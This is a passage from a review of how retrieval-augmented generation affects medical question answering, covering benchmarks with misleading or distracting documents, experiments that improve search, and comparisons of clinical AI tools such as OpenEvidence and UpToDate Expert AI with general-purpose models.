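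One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the correct document and to 45 mg when the document was altered to give that dose. It kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the benchmark, models were less likely to adopt a figure the further it was from their own answer, so they are most likely to repeat a document's error when it is plausible.

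The table shows how often, across all six subjects, each model gave the document's answer when only the document was right and when only the model's own answer had been right.

| Model | Used a correct document (%) | Gave up a correct answer for a false one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 60.8 |
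| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 | 79.3 | 52.9 |

A high figure in the last column is not simply a defect, because the prompt told the models to use the retrieved text, and RAG is useful only if a model will replace an old dose with a revised one. A model often cannot distinguish a revision from a misprint using a single document. But Claude Opus used correct documents as often as GPT-4o and adopted false answers about half as often, so a generator can resist more errors without ignoring good evidence.

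Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the unaided answer whenever the model was relatively more confident in it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also ignored correct documents more often. The benchmark contains far more false documents than a curated medical corpus would, so its error rates do not apply directly to clinical systems.

The dose questions also test sufficient evidence more cleanly than the PubMedQA experiment, because the researchers knew that the document contained the answer. The correct document raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 57.8% to 86.3%, and Claude Opus's from 56.6% to 82.7%. Even with that document, both models got about one dose in six or seven wrong. GPT-4o scored at least 92% in each of the other subjects. Drug pages may be harder because they often list several doses for different conditions.

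Adding four similar documents to the correct one lowered dose accuracy to 81.9% for GPT-4o and 71.9% for Claude Opus. Both scores were still well above the models' accuracy without documents, whereas the PubMedQA scores with 20 unrelated documents were not. Extra documents can also dilute bad evidence. Across all subjects, they reduced the share of cases in which GPT-4o adopted a false answer from 58% to 38%.

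### Distracting sentences and textbook paragraphs

Irrelevant text can mislead a model even if it makes no claim about the answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025), Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each question in MedQA. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, each of which included a medical term from one of the wrong options. Some used the term in a non-medical sense, and others attributed a condition to a bystander or a pet.

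In one question, a man has slurred speech and smells of alcohol. The added sentence was about his aunt's friend, who carries candy for low blood sugar. GPT-4o chose low blood sugar as the diagnosis and cited the candy as support.

Across 29 models, adding text that used a medical term in a non-medical sense lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 points, and adding details about a bystander lowered it by 1.3 to 17.9. Proprietary models lost just under 4 points on average, compared with about 11 for general open models. Models that scored higher on the original questions generally lost less, and the reasoning models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the most robust. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) reports a similar result for neurosurgery board questions, where distractors lowered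 the accuracy of every model tested.

Unlike retrieved passages, these sentences appear in an exam question, where almost every detail may be a clue. In another example, GPT-4o's reasoning called the added sentence a "hint". A model might ignore the same sentence in a passage labelled as a search result.

Vishwanath and colleagues also tested retrieval by using MedCPT to find the most similar paragraph in *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, and adding it to the prompt. Most models did worse, with changes in accuracy ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. The researchers conclude that even high-quality context can distract models.

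The paragraph came from a high-quality textbook but was chosen only by similarity, so it may not have answered the question. Paragraphs further down the ranking had about the same effect on accuracy as the top one, which suggests that the top one seldom contained the needed fact. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of a weak search and the generator's response to it. The accuracy that models lost to the distracting sentences explained only about a sixth of the variation in their losses here.

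A more realistic distraction is a true statement about the wrong case, like the prolactin limit that misled GPT-4o in Kim and colleagues' study. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 959 general-knowledge questions and six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. For a question about a state's minimum wage on a given date, for example, a misleading passage could correctly give the wage for another year, while a matched false passage gave that same wage for the year in question.

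The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong answer given in the misleading passage, counting only questions it had answered correctly without any passage.

| Misleading passage | Alone (%) | With the correct passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another case | 29.3 | 0.9 |
| False | 75.4 | 21.0 |

True passages about the wrong case caused almost no errors when the correct passage was also present, which supports attributing many such errors to the retriever. The generator is still partly responsible when the correct passage is missing. Among questions where models correctly judged, in a separate task, that a passage did not apply, they still chose its answer 20.3% of the time.

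When the models received both a correct and a false passage, they chose the false answer 38.1% of the time if the false passage came first and 3.9% if the correct one did. The ranking of passages can therefore affect the answer even when the search has found the evidence.

Wang and colleagues also told models to use only passages that applied to the question and to decline to answer if none did. This roughly halved the errors caused by true but inapplicable passages, mainly because the models declined far more often. Accuracy fell even when the correct passage was present. None of the questions was specifically medical, and each passage made only one claim, so longer clinical documents could cause more confusion.

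### Retrieval in a record-writing task

Retrieved text might also disrupt a model's output without misleading it about any fact. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models write fictional lung cancer records, with and without two retrieved PubMed abstracts. Software checked whether each record was complete, used recognised medical terms and had a consistent cancer stage, so the experiment tested the validity of the output rather than question answering.

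With retrieval, the pass rate of Llama-3.3-70B rose from 87.5% to 100%, while that of ClinicalCamel-70B, a model adapted to medicine, fell from 22.9% to 13.8%. GPT-4o passed every time with and without retrieval. Challa and colleagues conclude that developers should test retrieval separately for each generator.

That advice is sensible, but the results are weak evidence about how models handle passages. ClinicalCamel's output collapsed abruptly at about the 85th of 160 runs, and the remaining 75 contained no recognised medical terms. All 22 records that passed must therefore have come from the first 85 runs, a pass rate of 26%, which is slightly better than without retrieval. A technical fault is at least as likely to explain the collapse as distraction by the passages. The researchers suspect a limit on prompt length or a problem with the prompt template, which they had to add because the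 model came without one.

Llama's gain is uncertain too. All 24 of its failures without retrieval were on the check for recognised terms, but it passed that check every time in three other batches without retrieval. The paper attributes those perfect scores to the required diagnosis codes, but the record format was the same in the batch with the failures.

### False claims and newer models

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of recent models, is closer to ClashEval than to the experiments with irrelevant text. It added false medical claims to 10,932 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the model saw a single claim supporting a wrong option. In another, it saw a true statement for the correct option and false claims for all the others.

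A single false claim lowered average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. Depending on the amount of reasoning, GPT-5.4 changed 36–40% of its correct answers to wrong ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 40–43%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 62–65%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly but made Gemini worse.

When the true statement appeared alongside the false one, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added claims. GPT-5.4 lost only 4% to 8% of its correct answers and the other strong commercial models lost less than 10%, while some open or medical models lost up to 52%. The best current models are fairly good at choosing between true and false claims but often accept a false claim when it appears alone. They are therefore much less likely to be misled if the search also finds the correct evidence.

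These failure rates are probably somewhat too high. Reviewers with clinical backgrounds found that the original answer was still clearly correct in only 84% of the items they checked, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. The claims were also written to support a particular wrong option, which few passages in a medical corpus would do. However, many claims were presented in a way that resembled RAG. Those attributed to guidelines or clinical documents overturned 69.5% of correct answers, compared with 18.5% for those presented as a patient's belief.

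It is unclear whether resistance to bad passages has improved since ClashEval. GPT-5.4's rate is lower than GPT-4o's in the older test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's is higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash's. The two benchmarks also use different questions and kinds of falsehood. None of these 2026 studies repeats the test with 20 unrelated documents on a frontier model, so the effect of such noise on these models is still unknown.

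Zhou and colleagues found that warning models that the added context might be false reduced the failure rate by 10 to 14 percentage points on a sample of 600 questions. They also tested web search, which did much more for the stronger of two Gemini models. On a set of especially hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate with a single false claim fell from 81.5% to 16.1% when it could search for evidence and check its sources. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still failed 40.7% of the time with the same tools.

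## Experiments that improve retrieval and measure the gain

If poor retrieval limits accuracy, better search should improve accuracy without any change to the generator. Kim and colleagues' annotators found that conventional RAG missed most of the facts an answer needed. The team then made two changes to the search and tested nine models with and without them.

### Searching with draft reasoning and filtering the results

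The first change is to search with the model's draft answer instead of the question. The model writes this draft, including its step-by-step reasoning, without seeing any passages. The generator then receives the original question and the retrieved passages, but not the draft. This should help most with exam questions, which often describe symptoms without naming a disease. If the draft names a likely disease, the retriever can find passages about it.

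The second change is a filter that removes irrelevant passages. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to judge, "Yes" or "No", whether a passage contains evidence for a question, using 3,200 question–passage pairs from the expert annotation, 16 for each of the 200 questions. The filter checks the top 256 passages and keeps the highest-ranked ones it accepts, up to 32. If it accepts none, the answering model works without retrieval.

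On questions left out of its training, the filter had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.62. Accepting every passage would score about 0.36. Without training on the expert labels, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.52 and GPT-4o scored 0.44. The labels clearly helped, but the filter still makes many mistakes.

### Results for nine models

The researchers tested this improved pipeline on 2,374 questions from five exam-style sets: MedQA, MedMCQA, medical parts of MMLU, and the harder MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA. They also used 1,278 patient cases with four answer options, published in the JAMA journals as Clinical Challenges. The table shows each model's accuracy on the exam sets without retrieval, and the change in percentage points with conventional RAG or the improved pipeline.

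| Model | Exams, no retrieval (%) | Exams, conventional | Exams, improved | JAMA, conventional | JAMA, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | −0.3 | +3.1 | not tested | not tested |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | −1.1 | +0.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | −1.4 | +1.3 | not tested | not tested |
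| GPT-4o | 75.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | −0.7 | +1.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | −2.0 | −1.0 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved pipeline beat conventional RAG for every model, by 0.4 to 4.5 points on the exams and 4.0 to 5.3 on the JAMA cases. Only the passages differed, so the gains are direct evidence that poor retrieval limited conventional RAG.

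Compared with no retrieval, the results depend on the model. Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.6 points on the exams, well beyond chance (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 8.6), while GPT-4o's gain of 0.5 points could easily be chance. The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did slightly worse than without retrieval. GPT-5.4's 1.0-point loss on the exams may be chance (−2.3 to +0.3), but its 2.6-point loss with conventional RAG is too large to be chance (−3.9 to −1.3). For GPT-5.4, then, better retrieval mainly recovered accuracy that conventional RAG had lost, and turning retrieval off would have recovered all of it.

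Kim and colleagues suggest that stronger models have already learned most of what common medical corpora contain, so the retrieved passages add little and can still mislead. The method may also keep accuracy close to the no-retrieval baseline. A draft that names a diagnosis tends to retrieve passages about that diagnosis, which could lead the model to repeat its first answer, right or wrong. Counting how often the final answer differed from the draft would help test this.

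The results also depend on the choice of questions. None of the five sets is about the research literature, where retrieval had helped GPT-4 and GPT-4o most. Even among exams, the effect of retrieval varied widely, which the averages don't show. Conventional RAG raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 9.2 points on MedMCQA but lowered it by 3.6 on MedQA, while the improved pipeline raised it by 12.0 and 6.8 points, respectively.

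### Which changes to the search mattered

Kim and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the exam sets.

| Gain over no retrieval, in points | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional RAG | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Filter only | +3.9 | +1.0 |
| Draft reasoning as the query only | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| Both | +6.6 | +2.6 |

The new query helped more than the filter, and it accounted for nearly all the gain for the 70-billion-parameter model. Replacing MedCPT with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a newer general-purpose encoder, did not consistently improve accuracy. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found that swapping retrievers made little difference, but they always searched with the original question, so they did not measure how much a better query could add.

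The choice of corpus also affected accuracy, and only the full combination of sources improved it on every type of question for both Llama models. Accuracy on the JAMA cases fell when the corpus was Wikipedia alone or only textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines. Conventional RAG's gains stayed small from 1 passage to 64, while the improved pipeline's gains generally grew as the passage limit rose.

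Searching with a draft can fail when the draft is wrong. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. The model's draft favoured parvovirus B19, a common childhood virus, so the search focused on parvovirus and found no evidence for ehrlichiosis. It is hard to call this a retriever error, since the retriever searched for what the generator had written. The method probably works best when the draft is nearly right and needs a detail confirmed, and worst when the draft names the wrong disease.

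Expert annotation of a small sample of 27 JAMA cases, again with Llama-3.1-8B, supports this. The share of the top eight passages that were relevant rose from 41.7% with conventional RAG to 53.7% with the improved pipeline, and the share of must-have statements that the passages supported rose from 33.6% to 41.1%. The gains came in cases where the search had already found something relevant, while the number of cases with no relevant passage went from five to six.

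The evidence improved by 7.5 points, but the answers improved by only 1.2. In 45 cases, including those 27, the share of must-have statements in the answers was 42.8% without retrieval, 44.2% with conventional RAG and 45.4% with the improved pipeline. Earlier, the 200-question annotation suggested that perfect retrieval would add 8.7 points to Llama's completeness, which implies a gain of about 1.0 point for an improvement of this size. The agreement may be luck, since the 95% interval for the observed gain runs from −3.3 to 5.6 points.

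Statement-level factuality was 88.8% without retrieval, 87.4% with conventional RAG and 91.1% with the improved pipeline, but these differences could be due to chance. Even with the improved pipeline, 36.3% of the passages the model cited were irrelevant, so readers could not rely on the citations despite the higher factuality score.

### Patient records from dermatology

Public exam questions may have been in the models' training data, but Kim and colleagues found few signs of memorised questions, and leaving those out hardly changed the results. They also tested the pipeline on 2,019 private records of dermatology consultations at two hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. Each model read the part of the consultation note before the doctor's assessment, without photographs, and ranked the possible diagnoses. The records had to stay on approved computers, so the researchers tested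 only the two Llama models.

Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B ranked a documented diagnosis first in 44.2% of cases. Conventional RAG raised this by 8.2 points and the improved pipeline by 10.5 points. For the 70-billion-parameter model, conventional RAG made no clear difference on any measure, but the improved pipeline raised the same score by 5.3 points, to 64.0%. These gains, measured on real clinical notes, are larger than those on the exams. It is unclear whether GPT-5.4 would have gained anything.

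Dermatologists also judged Llama-3.1-8B's diagnoses for 40 of the patients without knowing which method had produced them. At least one of the top three diagnoses was clinically appropriate in 72.5% of cases without retrieval, 75.0% with conventional RAG and 85.0% with the improved pipeline. The difference between the improved pipeline and conventional RAG is only four patients, which could be due to chance. Each approach missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases. Better retrieval therefore showed no sign of preventing the most dangerous errors, although 40 cases are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

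### Five search strategies on the same questions

Bal and Puhan compared five search strategies on 250 BioASQ questions: plain vector search, a hybrid that merges vector and BM25 results, re-ranking of the top 30 passages from vector search, multi-query search, and a diversity strategy. Multi-query search has GPT-4o-mini rephrase the question in three ways, searches with each version, and favours passages that appear in several sets of results. The diversity strategy selects from 40 passages and avoids those similar to ones it has already chosen.

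The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence intervals. Recall here is how fully the passages covered the needed evidence, and answer relevancy is how directly the answer addressed the question.

| Strategy | Precision | Recall | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector search | 0.809 (0.766–0.846) | 0.887 (0.856–0.921) | 0.695 (0.661–0.726) |
| Hybrid | 0.817 (0.782–0.853) | 0.874 (0.839–0.907) | 0.696 (0.664–0.731) |
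| Re-ranking | 0.852 (0.818–0.885) | 0.852 (0.814–0.889) | 0.701 (0.669–0.737) |
| Multi-query | 0.671 (0.630–0.709) | 0.839 (0.804–0.877) | 0.680 (0.647–0.714) |
| Diversity | 0.824 (0.788–0.859) | 0.775 (0.728–0.813) | 0.658 (0.620–0.692) |

The five search strategies differed much more in precision than in the scores of their answers. Multi-query search was 18 points less precise than re-ranking, but its answers scored only 2 points lower for relevancy. The answers' agreement with the retrieved passages was nearly the same for all five strategies, between 0.893 and 0.902. This might suggest that the generator works well despite irrelevant passages, but the study did not measure whether the answers were correct, and GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded them.

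The search was also unusually easy. The corpus had only 40,181 passages, including the evidence for every question, and plain vector search already had a recall of 0.887, so more sophisticated strategies had little room to improve on it. Kim and colleagues searched a far larger corpus, and their conventional search covered less than half of the required facts.

Multi-query search and draft reasoning both rewrite the question, but only draft reasoning helped, probably because a draft can name a disease or drug that the question doesn't mention, while a paraphrase adds no information. BioASQ questions usually name their subject already, so Bal and Puhan's paraphrases mostly brought in passages on neighbouring topics.

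Bal and Puhan also ran the system without retrieved passages. Answer relevancy fell to 0.287, which they take as proof that good answers come from retrieval rather than from what the model learned in training. But they kept the prompt that tells the model to answer only from the documents, and a model that follows it with no documents will refuse to answer. A fair no-retrieval baseline needs a prompt that lets the model answer from its training.

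Another BioASQ experiment had similarly small effects. *Beyond text* (Venkatesh, Sudhakaran and Om Kumar, 2026) searched for relevant figures in papers and then ranked text from the same papers higher. A 0-to-1 score for how high the first relevant passage appears rose from 0.833 to 0.836. Adding the figures' captions to the prompt helped raise word overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-L) from 0.262 to 0.268.

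### Searching more than once

Some questions need facts that a single search is unlikely to find together. For example, to say which chromosome carries the gene behind a rare disease, a system may first have to identify the gene and then search for its location. In i-MedRAG, the model asks follow-up questions and searches again. Kim and colleagues mention this method as a possible way to find more specialised evidence.

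*MedHopper* (Taktashov, Biziukova et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind built around Qwen2.5-7B. The system sorts each question by type, and if the question needs several steps, it finds up to three intermediate facts and adds each to the next search. It then checks that the answer is the right type and that the passages support it. If not, it rewrites the query and tries again, up to three times.

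The full system gave exactly the right answer to 55% of 1,000 questions, each built from two linked Wikipedia pages, compared with 50% for a single search and 52% for the full system without query rewriting. Repeated search therefore helped, even though the software classed only about a quarter of the questions as needing several steps.

However, GPT-4o scored 59.1% on the same test with a simple prompt and no retrieval. Retrieval may still have helped Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, but Taktashov and colleagues did not test that model without it. Of the two systems, GPT-4o without retrieval was the better choice. The best entry in the competition scored 87.3%.

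Some errors clearly did not come from search. When asked which process forms new blood cells, the full system answered "leukopoiesis", which forms only white blood cells, while several simpler versions correctly answered "haematopoiesis". Exact matching can also mark an answer wrong because of its form, for example when it names a band on a chromosome instead of the chromosome.

Agents, which decide what to search for and when to stop, can do worse than a single search. Lee and colleagues gave two "deep research" models the same case reports that their conventional RAG systems searched. The deep research version of OpenAI's o4-mini answered 53.5% of the questions correctly and DR Tulu answered 19.9%, compared with about 82% for GPT-5.2 with conventional RAG. The comparison mixes different models, and the strict grading may have penalised long reports.

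The same study shows that the choice of retriever can matter. BGE-large, a general-purpose encoder, gave most models their highest accuracy and was also the best at finding the right report. This differs from Kim and colleagues' result with a new encoder, probably because each of these questions depends on one particular report. Without that report, a model is much less likely to answer correctly, whereas many different passages may help with an exam question.

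The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* found that systems with agents, retrieval or medical fine-tuning ranked the right diagnosis first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models used alone. In four papers that tested both types of system on the same cases, the gains ranged from 4.5 to 36 points. The review groups the three methods together, so these figures do not show how much retrieval contributed.

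### Searching structured databases

A system can also retrieve facts from databases instead of passages from documents. *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks* (Joy and Su, 2025) used BioThings Explorer, a service that queries 61 biomedical sources. The system looks up the drug and disease in a question, collects the recorded links between them and other entities, and turns each link into a short sentence, such as "drug X inhibits gene Y". The model receives these sentences with the question.

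Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.8% and GPT-4o's from 69.8% to 78.6% on 798 questions about which gene matters most in how a given drug treats a given disease. On these questions, giving the smaller model a good source of facts improved accuracy more than switching to the larger model.

GPT-4o gained less from retrieval than GPT-4o-mini because it had fewer errors to correct. Retrieval corrected 119 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 245 of GPT-4o-mini's. The net gains imply that it also turned about 49 of GPT-4o's right answers wrong and about 47 of GPT-4o-mini's, so the harm was almost the same for both.

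Retrieval made little overall difference on 842 questions asking for a drug that treats a disease through a particular biological process. The number of GPT-4o answers that closely matched the reference rose from 129 to 144. Some answers that did not match may have been correct, since several drugs may treat the same disease in the same way.

Retrieval had a considerable advantage in these tests. Joy and Su had already identified the drugs, diseases and processes in the questions and matched them to database identifiers. A clinician's question may contain misspellings, brand names or a description with no diagnosis, and a system that looks up the wrong entity will return precise but irrelevant facts. The questions also concerned the kind of link that such databases record, unlike most questions about patient care.

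### Knowledge the model does not have

Defenders of RAG can reply that exams are the wrong test because they rarely cover new drugs, revised guidelines or local protocols, where medicine most needs retrieval.

The earlier formula shows why questions of that kind could change which component is the limit. Suppose a guideline has changed and a model without retrieval always gives the old advice. Irrelevant passages cannot lower its accuracy, which is already zero. If it answers correctly 80% of the time when it has the new text, and the search finds that text for 40% of questions, retrieval adds 32 points. Perfect retrieval would add another 48, while a generator that always used the text correctly would add only 8. (These numbers are invented.)

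*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of revised guidance. The researchers took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines current in February 2025 and wrote a conflicting "outdated" version of each, for example by changing an age limit from 60 to 70. A model then turned these into 4,290 patient scenarios, half with the current advice and half with the false version, and the models under test had to accept or reject the advice.

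Without retrieval, GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones. The researchers then let six models search the 195 current recommendations and read the two best matches. The search found the right recommendation 92% of the time, and all six models accepted more of the current recommendations than they had without retrieval.

But retrieval made two small models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, worse at rejecting outdated advice. When Llama-3-8B accepted at least one version in a pair, it accepted both contradictory versions 70% of the time with retrieval, up from 45% without it. The search had nearly always found the correct text, so most of these errors came from the generator. The false version differed from the correct one by only a detail, and the models may have taken a similar passage as confirmation.

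Fine-tuning the generators to prefer the current advice, while keeping the same search, reduced that share to 26% for Llama-3-8B and 10% for Ministral-8B. But the training used the same 195 recommendations as the test, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a new guideline.

This is not a strict test of new knowledge, because the outdated advice was invented and many of the "current" recommendations may predate the models' training by years. The search also covered only current advice, whereas a hospital's corpus may contain both the old guideline and the new one.

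Lee and colleagues test the reply differently, with questions from case reports that go beyond standard guidelines. GPT-5.2 gained up to 26 points, which shows that retrieval can greatly help a strong recent model when the corpus has specific information the model lacks or can't recall. The reports appeared after 2022, but some may still have been in GPT-5.2's training data. The corpus also contained the source report for every question, which a doctor with an unusual patient can't count on.

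The rare-disease review also compares retrieval with fine-tuning on diseases missing from the data used to fine-tune a model called MINT. MINT ranked the right diagnosis first in 7.0% of these cases, compared with 47.6% for diseases in its training data. A system with retrieval ranked the right diagnosis first in 13.8% of the cases with unfamiliar diseases, so it was more accurate than MINT but still wrong in most of them.

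A stricter experiment would use recommendations that changed after a model's training ended, and a corpus with both the old and new versions. It would compare the model's answers with no retrieval, with ordinary search, and with the new text supplied directly. The difference in accuracy between the last two would show how much accuracy was lost through search, and any errors that remained with the new text would come from the generator. Hospitals could run the same test on their own protocols, which public models are unlikely to have seen.

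## Comparisons of clinical AI tools with general-purpose models

Many doctors who use RAG do so through commercial clinical AI tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. These tools search medical literature or a publisher's own reference articles and write an answer from what they find. Their makers market them as a solution to the hallucinations of general chatbots, as Palmer reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026).

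Two large comparisons of clinical AI tools with general-purpose models reached opposite results. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that the general models did better. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, revised July 2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, found that clinical tools made fewer potentially severe errors. Neither result isolates the effect of retrieval, because both studies compared finished products, which differ in much more than their search.

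### Queries from one hospital's clinicians

Vishwanath and colleagues compared two clinical tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, with three general-purpose models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They tested all five on 500 questions from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench (health conversations that OpenAI published with a grading rubric for each), and 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone Health had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. Both clinical tools scored below all three general-purpose models on every set.

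The 100 clinician queries are the best evidence of the three because they were previously unpublished and physicians scored the answers. Twelve US physicians, three per answer, rated correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had produced each answer. The results below come from the study's *Peer Review File* and include AI Overview, the automatic summary in Google's search results.

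| System | Average rating (1–4) | Queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers (Krippendorff's α of 0.10 to 0.20), although 89% to 95% of their ratings were within one point of each other. Each average is based on 300 ratings, so the gap between the general models and the clinical tools is more reliable than the score of any one answer.

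Refusals may account for much of UpToDate's low score. If the physicians gave every refusal a 1 on all four scales, and those ratings counted towards the average, UpToDate averaged about 3.68 on the queries it answered, level with the best general models. If they gave every refusal a 2, that average is 3.44.

The refusals may also reflect how the tool uses retrieval. UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer, designed it to answer from UpToDate's articles. In *A measured approach to evaluating AI at the point of care*, the company estimates that 3.9% of 15,681 claims may have come from the model's own knowledge, about the same as the test's background noise. A tool limited to these articles has to refuse when its search fails or the articles don't cover the question.

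OpenEvidence rarely refused to answer. Its lowest score was for clarity, where it averaged 2.84, the lowest of any system. If the overall rating is the mean of the four scales, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, still below the general models' overall ratings.

The physicians' comments suggest that the problem was one of content as well as style. Vishwanath and colleagues sorted the comments on low-scoring answers by type of error. Twelve comments faulted OpenEvidence for leaving out safety-critical information, compared with two to four for each general model. Only four faulted it for factual errors, compared with three each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. Comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, so these counts are only a rough guide.

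The study found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations. This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because the physicians probably flagged very few answers. The test statistic for harm was 4.00, which is the value two flagged answers out of 600 would give if they came from different systems and different queries. The statistic for hallucination was 5.00, which is the value a single flagged answer would give. Some larger counts produce the same values, but if so few answers were flagged, no test could have distinguished the systems.

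### Objections from reviewers and companies

The researchers added the physician ratings in response to peer review. The first submission used only the two public benchmarks, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the sole grader for HealthBench. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the top-scoring models, and that the general models might have seen the public questions in training. Another objection was that the researchers had queried the clinical tools through a web browser but the general models through an API, a direct connection for software. Browser versions can have hidden instructions and length limits that affect the answers.

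Vishwanath and colleagues added private queries and ratings from blinded physicians, and replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were also the general-purpose models being tested, so the reviewer still considered the grading circular. The researchers agreed that the physicians' ratings should be the primary evidence.

They replied that they had used a browser because the clinical tools had no public API. They also declined to equalise the length and format of the answers, because layout and wordiness affect how useful an answer is to a doctor. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare products as doctors find them, but it leaves open how well the underlying systems could perform. Wu and colleagues tested clinical products both manually and through an API, and the manual results were worse in every available comparison, although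 the two rounds of testing took place at slightly different times.

The clinical tools were also at a disadvantage on the public benchmarks because the researchers collected their answers between September and November 2025, but collected the general models' answers in February 2026. The general models also had web search, so they might have found some of the public questions and their answers online. Neither problem affects the private queries, which the researchers put to all the systems in February 2026.

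The companies objected after the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) that OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology. The company's critique, which Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*, began with contamination. UpToDate objected that the study had a small, non-reproducible sample and no rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers had published their rating criteria and some sample queries, but not all 100, so outsiders can't check the selection. Keeping queries private does, however, keep them out of future training data.

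OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for its API to power a competing medical AI at their hospital, and that the paper came after it refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, responded that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and institution required. A competing interest could have influenced the choice of queries or the study's design, but it is less likely to have influenced the ratings, since the physicians did not know which system they were rating.

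Contamination and biased grading are good reasons to give little weight to the MedQA and HealthBench results, but they do not explain why 12 blinded physicians preferred the general models on private queries.

### Severe errors in specialist consultations

Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark from written requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They selected ten cases from each of ten specialties and changed details to protect patients' privacy. They also made ten variants of each case by altering details that should not affect the advice. The benchmark therefore has 1,100 tasks based on only 100 independent cases.

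In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medication. The researchers present the two responses as examples of a stronger and a weaker answer, respectively.

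To score such answers, they had eight language models propose good and bad actions for every case. After duplicates were merged, three physicians rated each of the 4,249 remaining actions from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means that a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action that scored 3 or less is an error of commission, because a doctor should not take it. Scores from 4 to 6 count as uncertain.

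The further a score is from 5, the more serious the error. Scores of 1 and 9 mark severe errors, 2 and 8 moderate ones, and 3 and 7 mild ones. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Gemini models then matched each answer to the list of actions. They agreed with physicians (κ = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) about as closely as physicians agreed with one another (κ = 0.78).

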